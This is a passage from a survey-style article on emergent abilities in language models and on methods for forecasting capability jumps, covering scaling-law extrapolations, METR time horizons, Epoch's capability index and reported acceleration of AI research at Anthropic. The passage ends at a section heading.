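1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 percent of passages. Mathematical results about random networks of links then limit how many skills can have a much higher error rate.
2. Increase both parameters and data tenfold. The excess loss roughly halves, so the model makes mistakes on about 5 percent of passages.
3. Join the passages in random pairs. At most 10 percent of the pairs contain a mistake, and each pair uses twice as many skills.
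4. The limit that applied to single skills before the increase now applies to pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10^32 possible groups of eight, far more than any training text can contain. A model that is competent at most of them must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Skill-Mix* by asking chatbots to write short texts using randomly chosen skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time, and a probability calculation suggested that it could not have seen all these combinations in training. This supports the claim that models combine skills, but it doesn't test how fast the ability grows with scale.

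Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually and the improvement looks sudden only on a logarithmic scale. Their theory explains why a model may gain a vast number of combined abilities while its loss changes little, but it doesn't predict a jump in any one of them. It also assumes the scaling law instead of deriving it, and its guarantees hold only for text like the training data.

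### Percolation

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how changing the data shifts the point at which a model suddenly improves. They trained a transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together. For instance, a telephone can ring but not walk. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes.

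The model learned the grammar after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to match verbs with suitable nouns rose suddenly from almost zero to perfect, and soon afterwards the model became much better at unscrambling sentences. Its ability to match nouns with descriptions stayed low until about 10,000 steps, then climbed to 30 to 35 percent. Memorised pairs could account for at most 20 percent, so the model must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

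Lubana and colleagues explain the last change with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join up into a large connected network. Draw a dot for each noun and each property, and a line between two dots whenever they appear together in a training sentence. If the model has seen that men can walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers can walk, a path of lines connects "lawyer" to "stoic", even if no sentence contains both. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters. A large cluster appears when the number of lines reaches about

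√(number of nouns × number of properties).

One class in the experiment had 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, for 162,000 possible pairs. The formula puts the threshold at about 400 pairs, or 0.25 percent of the total. Beyond this point, the model has a path to many pairs it has not seen. The largest cluster grows continuously from the threshold, so the theory predicts a bend in the curve followed by steady growth. The scores that Du and colleagues plotted against loss had a similar shape.

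The theory predicts that the time before the bend grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the bend in the matching scores moved as predicted. But the point at which the model learned to unscramble descriptive sentences moved with the 1.5th power, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold. They can't yet explain this. When they doubled the number of nouns, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the one for matching stayed at 0.5. The theory therefore worked for the structure it describes but not for a task that depends on that structure, and a safety tester would be measuring the task. Applying the theory to a real language model would also require knowing which structure in the data to count.

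### Fitting a threshold and a sharpness

A simpler approach is to fit a curve to the scores without explaining what happens inside the network. In 2025, *Phase-Transitional Scaling* proposed describing emergent abilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that has a threshold T and a sharpness γ. A standard version is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−γ(x − T))),

where x is a measure of scale, such as the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The score is halfway up at x = T, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the way takes 4.4/γ units of x. With γ = 4.4 this takes a tenfold increase in compute, and with γ = 1.1 it takes a 10,000-fold increase.

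The paper reports that the sigmoid held up in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities. Data complexity explained 89 percent of the variation in thresholds, and training dynamics explained 76 percent of the variation in sharpness. The sigmoid's predictions on data outside the fit were four times as accurate as a power law's.

A good sigmoid fit shows that two numbers can summarise a curve, which is useful for comparing abilities. It doesn't show that the change was abrupt, since the same formula fits a rise over a 10,000-fold range. Almost any score with a floor and a ceiling, even one that rises only because of exact-match grading, looks roughly like an S if the models cover the whole range between them. A power law has no ceiling, so it is a weak alternative to compare the sigmoid against. An S-shaped average can also hide a mixture of successful and failed training runs, which fits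 the explanation of sudden breakthroughs in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade.

The paper also reports that curves from different network designs collapse onto one curve, which accounts for 94 percent of the variance. But any set of sigmoids will collapse this way if one shifts each by its own fitted threshold and stretches it by its fitted sharpness. The link between data complexity and the threshold is more informative, because a developer could in principle measure complexity before training. Without such a link, a developer can learn almost nothing about T or γ from models that still score at the floor, since a distant steep rise and a gentle one slightly later both look flat at first.

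### Emergence and phase transitions in physics

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that a jump in a score is not emergence in the scientific sense. In physics, a system has emergent properties when a simpler description can predict its behaviour without tracking its parts, whether or not anything changes suddenly. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without following each molecule.

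A sudden change doesn't require emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once its last control loop is added. Its performance then jumps, but no new level of organisation appears. They think training may "program" a language model in a similar way, because it adjusts every parameter individually using a vast amount of human knowledge. Water molecules, by contrast, are all alike and organise themselves into ice without such instruction. Systems that learn can still show emergence, but researchers have to find it inside the network.

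One possible case is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal representation of the board, but later work suggested that this was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model relied on it was weak. The case also involved no jump with scale. A more relevant candidate is a drop in loss that coincides with a new internal structure, as happened when BERT developed syntactic attention.

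Researchers disagree about what should count as emergent. McKenzie requires only that the whole has a property that its parts lack, as water is wet but a single molecule is not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* uses a similar standard and supports its case with networks' extreme sensitivity to their starting conditions. Changing one initial parameter by one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as starting again from random values. Krakauer and colleagues would also require a simpler description of the whole, which unpredictability from the parts does not supply.

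The term "phase transition" has a stricter meaning. Physicists vary a control parameter, such as temperature, and track an order parameter, which measures a specific structure, such as the regular arrangement of molecules in a crystal. The structure is present in only one of the two phases, and several properties of the material change with it. In a small system the change is spread over a range of temperatures, but it becomes sharper as the system grows. Near many transitions, the order parameter follows a power law.

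The grokking and artificial-language experiments come closest to this among neural networks. In both, researchers could vary the amount of data separately and measure a known structure, such as a circuit or a grammar. Lubana and colleagues also call an ability emergent only when several tasks improve together, which helps distinguish a change in the network from a quirk of one test.

Nobody has yet shown that the benchmark jumps in large language models are phase transitions. "Scale" usually combines parameters, data and compute, and the internal structure behind most of the jumps hasn't been identified. To show that a jump was a phase transition, researchers would have to vary one quantity while holding the others fixed, measure that structure directly, and repeat the experiment in increasingly large networks to see whether the change became sharper.

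## Attempts to forecast jumps before they happen

Forecasting is a practical test of the dispute about emergence, since developers can prepare for a steep rise that they foresee. A rise is much easier to forecast when smaller models already show some of the ability, because forecasters can extend a curve that has started to rise instead of predicting when a flat one will start.

### Extrapolating pass rates

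The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that software can check. The prediction came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Their pass rates roughly followed

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^−k,

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

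However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. The result is good evidence that developers can predict a rise across a thousandfold increase in compute once the rise has begun. OpenAI also concedes that some abilities remain hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, the company's earlier models got worse with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

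Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a way to measure much lower pass rates. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem until it succeeds once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts is the estimated pass rate. By the same reasoning as in the p^L argument, with N for the number of parameters,

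pass rate ≈ e^(−c × N^−α).

Suppose a model of size N has a pass rate of exp(−c × N^−α), and c × N^−α is 11.5 for the smallest model and halves with each tenfold increase in size. Five models, each ten times larger than the last, then have pass rates of 0.001, 0.3, 6, 24 and 49 percent. An ordinary test would put the first two at or near zero, but someone who drew enough samples from those two models could have predicted the rise.

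Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The best of their four forecasts was for HumanEval, where they predicted a pass rate of 5.987 percent and the model achieved 5.990 percent. On Emoji Movie, which involves naming a film from a row of emojis, they predicted 0.31 percent and the model scored 0.26 percent, so the forecast was 19 percent too high. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and it failed at least 94 percent of attempts on every task. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the method can predict the steep part of the curve.

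On five of eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, performance accelerated relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps that each follow the formula can't explain this, because the hardest step increasingly holds back the whole task. They suggest that the models contain several circuits for the task, and that one that improves faster with size takes over. This explanation fits the curves, but they fitted it after seeing the results. If it is right, an early trend could mislead a forecaster, because a circuit with no visible effect in small models could dominate in a large one.

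### Forecasts from a ladder of small models

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where a model can get some answers right by guessing. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast accuracy on such tests in two steps. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. Using these models, they first fitted a scaling law for the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

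| Task | Forecast accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 |
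| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 |

Across both target models, the forecasts for the first four tasks were off by at most about 2 points, and the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. The two largest errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates if the test measures a harmful ability.

Bhagia and colleagues made forecasting easier by dropping two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, on which the ladder models' scores didn't rise steadily with scale. They also counted the answer text with the lowest loss as the model's choice, instead of asking the model for a letter from A to D. Models can't reliably answer by letter until they have several billion parameters, so this scoring method avoided the need to forecast an ability that the ladder models were too small to show.

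Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two-step methods are inaccurate because errors in the first step carry over into the second. They predict accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are fitted constants and Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options, for example, 25 percent accuracy counts as 0 and 40 percent counts as 0.2. The curve has the same shape as in PassUntil, with compute in place of model size. On twelve benchmarks and models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison on the same set of models, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average and two-step methods by 4.4 to 4.7.

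That is an improvement, but the forecasts extrapolate much less far than those in the ladder study. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, and they warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Their forecasts also depend on the training data. Models they trained only on general web text scored at chance on code and mathematics.

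The choice of tasks may partly explain why these results differ from the finding by Lourie and colleagues that only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent) scale smoothly. Bhagia and colleagues removed irregular tasks before forecasting, while Lourie and colleagues counted them. Lourie and colleagues also classified the shapes of finished curves rather than measuring prediction errors, so the 39 percent is not a success rate for forecasts. But it does suggest that a forecaster who picks a task without first checking its curve will often pick an irregular one.

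Small models may not show which kind of curve a task's scores follow. In one set of results that Lourie and colleagues examined, BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in another study whose models covered a wider range.

Many of these methods start from loss forecasts, which also require care. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes scaling laws fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using different numbers of training configurations (combinations of settings such as the learning rate). No scaling law was visible with four configurations per model size, and the law was accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. Even with thorough tuning, small errors in the fit grow when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

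### Forecasts while every model still fails

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability using only models that score near chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task allows weaker models to do it, and that with more examples, still weaker models succeed. Their method works backwards from this:

1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data.
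2. For each amount of data D, find the pretraining loss E at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the curve E = k × (log D)^α + c.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open model family, using 3-billion-parameter checkpoints for the fit and larger models to check it. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

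A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly wide, because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in model size. In another forecast, Snell and colleagues estimated that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size, so the forecast has not been tested.

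Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method is the most direct attempt to predict an ability from models that have little or none of it. But it gives much less warning than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation. It also needs training examples, often several hundred, so a developer worried about a dangerous skill would have to create material that teaches it. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

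*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get information from models that fail a task, without fine-tuning them. The researchers give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. This can be informative because a model may be able to follow a solution that it could not have found. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens produces 80 proxies, and the researchers choose one for each task based on how well its early values predict its later ones.

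One test used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to fit curves relating each predictor to accuracy. These curves were then used to predict accuracy at the final checkpoint, after about 18 times as much training. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with the proxies, 5.9 with pretraining loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxies gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided most of the large errors.

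A developer partway through a training run would also have to forecast the proxy. Patel and colleagues did this separately on six reasoning benchmarks over about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3 percent of the proxy's range. They have not used proxies to forecast accuracy on reasoning tasks this hard, or tested the method on agents. The extrapolation results all come from one model's training, so nobody yet knows whether proxies measured on smaller models can predict a larger model's performance.

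### Forecasts from public models

Each model family comes in only a few sizes, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying factors explained about 97 percent of the variation in the models' scores on eight common benchmarks, and the first, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80 percent.

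Within each family, the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute. Plotting performance on a new task against the factors instead of compute therefore puts models from different developers on a common curve, which the researchers fitted with an S-shaped function.

They tested this on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They could often forecast where the stronger models would improve using only the weaker ones, many of which scored only slightly above chance, and the curves were steep but smooth. The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of models no better than GPT-3.5.

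Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. This test is better evidence than one on models that already existed, because the researchers could no longer adjust their formulas to fit the results.

The method predicts a new model's score on one task from that model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already exist. A developer can use it to decide which dangerous ability to examine first in a finished model. To predict the score before training, the developer would also have to guess how efficiently the new model will turn compute into ability, which varies between model families.

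In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how well the best models at each level of compute perform after all their later training. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98 percent of models should fall below, then checked it against models from the next period, usually three months long. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 percent. On difficult mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve more often than expected, especially in the earliest comparison.

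The result suggests that developers should update such a curve regularly, especially for abilities that later training stages improve. Models without later training scored far below the best models with it on mathematics, but close to them on tests of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the same range of compute, so they tested how well a forecast holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

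### Forecasts for AI agents

Because developers often keep the training compute of their leading models secret, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to forecast benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line relating release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' replies, and then an S-shaped curve relating that rating to benchmark scores. When they tested this method on past models, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from release date and 11.9 when predicting them directly from compute.

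In early 2025 they used the method to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, they predicted 54 percent for agents with a simple set-up and a few basic tools, and 87 percent for agents with the best publicly known tools and prompts. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, were 55 and 66 percent.

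Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6 points below the higher forecast, well within the typical error from the tests on past models. It is 27 points above the lower forecast, but that comparison is loose because Anthropic used a different set-up from the one in the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted them mostly to models that predated the spread of reasoning training.

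The forecasts were much less certain about dates. RE-Bench measures skill at AI research engineering, with human experts scoring 1. The central forecast was that agents would reach this level around December 2026, but the 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to use in deciding when to test.

### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

All these methods require someone to define the task first. PassUntil requires a person or program that can recognise a correct answer. Fine-tuning requires examples, the proxies require expert solutions, and observational scaling laws require scores from weaker models on the same task. None of them can produce a list of the abilities the next model will gain.

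The published forecast errors don't show how predictable new abilities are in general, because researchers didn't choose their tasks at random from everything a model might learn. People write benchmarks for skills they already have in mind, and forecasters prefer benchmarks on which some model has made progress. Ruan and colleagues, for example, chose tasks on which larger models were already known to improve. So although four of the ladder study's eight forecasts were accurate, we can't infer that half of all new abilities are predictable.

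Suppose a laboratory correctly forecasts its next model's scores on tests of hacking and virology. After release, users discover that the model can use the plants and road markings in a private photograph to work out where it was taken. Staff then write a test for this ability, run it on old checkpoints, and find that the score had been rising smoothly for a year. A curve fitted to the early checkpoints' scores would have predicted the ability, but nobody had a reason to test for it before users discovered it.

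Loss forecasts offer limited help in anticipating jumps. Models with the same pretraining data and the same loss tend to have similar abilities, so a sensible time for open-ended testing, without a fixed list of tasks, would be when a model reaches a loss that no earlier model has reached. Developers can estimate when that will happen, but the forecast won't show which abilities to look for and would miss those that come from reinforcement learning. If testers find an unexpected ability, sampling older models many times can show how long it has been developing and whether it is likely to improve quickly.

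## How fast frontier models have been improving

How often a developer needs to run open-ended tests depends on how fast models improve between releases. Researchers track this pace over calendar time with three main measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the length of the tasks a model can complete, and pretraining loss. They have reported an acceleration on each measure since 2024, but at different dates, and they disagree about the causes.

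### What one unit means

A single benchmark is a poor way to compare an old model with a new one, because a test that is hard enough for the new model gives the old one a score near zero. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The formula behind ECI is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A fitting procedure chooses these values for all models and benchmarks together, so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

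For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.22, a factor that depends on the benchmark's α.

The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, so although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, GPT-5 isn't necessarily 15 percent more capable. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page of scores for that model, lists it at 146 and the best of 242 models at 173. The gaps between models also depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Another curve might fit the scores equally well but stretch some gaps more than others.

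The research organisation METR uses a unit that is easier to picture. It gives AI agents software and research tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a human five hours, and it will still fail some shorter tasks.

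METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes, an increase of about six and a half doublings. The next doubling would add another 320 minutes, more than all the earlier ones combined. The same growth therefore accelerates sharply on a graph of minutes but rises steadily on a graph of doublings, and the data don't establish which graph correctly represents ability.

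A tenfold increase in time horizon can be a small or large step in difficulty, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a constant pace would seem to speed up as their horizons crossed the easy range. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour, so this effect may account for part of the rapid growth around that time.

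The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling times changed as follows.

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
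| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimates for the strongest models are the least certain because few tasks are hard enough for them. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the measurements of how long the tasks take people. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the real trend would be steeper than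 the published one.

Pretraining loss has the most exact unit. A fall of 0.1 nats always raises the geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct next token by about 10.5 percent. But a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a known gain in ability. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

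### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, separate lines for models with and without reasoning training, and a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards throughout, ranging from a very slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

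A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its error over the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a laboratory that releases models more often can seem to progress faster. The main conclusions held in all four.

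Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the analysis doesn't show whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating. Those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

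A single straight line fitted the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that RL training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and RL works best. They may all have risen faster for that reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

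METR's update of November 2026 also suggests that progress has been uneven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. That rate lies between January's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it doesn't by itself indicate further acceleration.

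METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks matter for forecasts of AI research because researchers have to choose questions and recognise good arguments as well as write code. A time horizon measured on software tasks could therefore overstate how much of a researcher's work a model can do.

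### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Public models lag behind the state of the art because laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data, including figures on pretraining, RL and training compute and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

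The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, which shows Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research and found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

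Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR was still free to state its overall conclusions about risk. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI or the analysis of bottlenecks. The missing evidence may not be decisive, since METR also reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

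Even the AECI figures can be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz notes that, using only the public models, one could argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. That is hard to defend once the internal models are added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos.

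The two readings lead to different forecasts because a steeper slope affects future growth and a one-time jump does not. The current trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. At 1.65 times the earlier pace, models would gain about 25 points over the next year, compared with about 30 if the pace has doubled.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when overall capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did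 not see the redacted material. The public evidence gives a range that starts at 1.3, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two.

### The two published loss series

OpenAI measured every model in its log-perplexity series, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted slopes of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, which means the average probability of the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17 percent a year in the second. The second slope is 7.1 times the first, but other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

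A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could distort the earlier slope. OpenAI adopted a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the series doesn't correct for it. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of code is 200 nats. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.80 per token. If a new tokenizer uses longer tokens and needs only 225, the loss is 0.89 per token, though the model predicts the passage equally well. That difference equals four years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change would make the slope before 2026 look too flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall since February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

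In December 2026, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Anthropic used different text and units from OpenAI, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

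Neither company has published the graph Raschka asked for, with training compute on the horizontal axis. Such a graph would help show whether the recent fall in loss came from bigger training runs or from better methods.

### A break in loss but not in ability

METR found no break in early 2026 in ECI or its own METR Capability Index that corresponds to the sevenfold change in the slope of the loss. If a lower loss makes models more capable, that change should show up in ability scores.

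The opposite mismatch had occurred earlier with GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their ECI capability scores as 127 and 149. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress. Kaplan attributes large gains of this kind to RL.

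In a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers proposed one explanation for both mismatches. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, because ECI and METR's index let models write at length. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

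Suppose an ability index rises by 14 points every year. In 2025, 12 points come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from lower loss. In 2026, 4 come from better use of long reasoning and 10 from lower loss. Loss then falls much faster in 2026 than in 2025, while the index rises in a straight line.

This is only a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. It also requires something of a coincidence, since the gains from long reasoning would have to slow at about the time the gains from pretraining sped up. A simpler possibility is that ability indices are too noisy to show a break less than a year old.

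### AI as the cause of faster research

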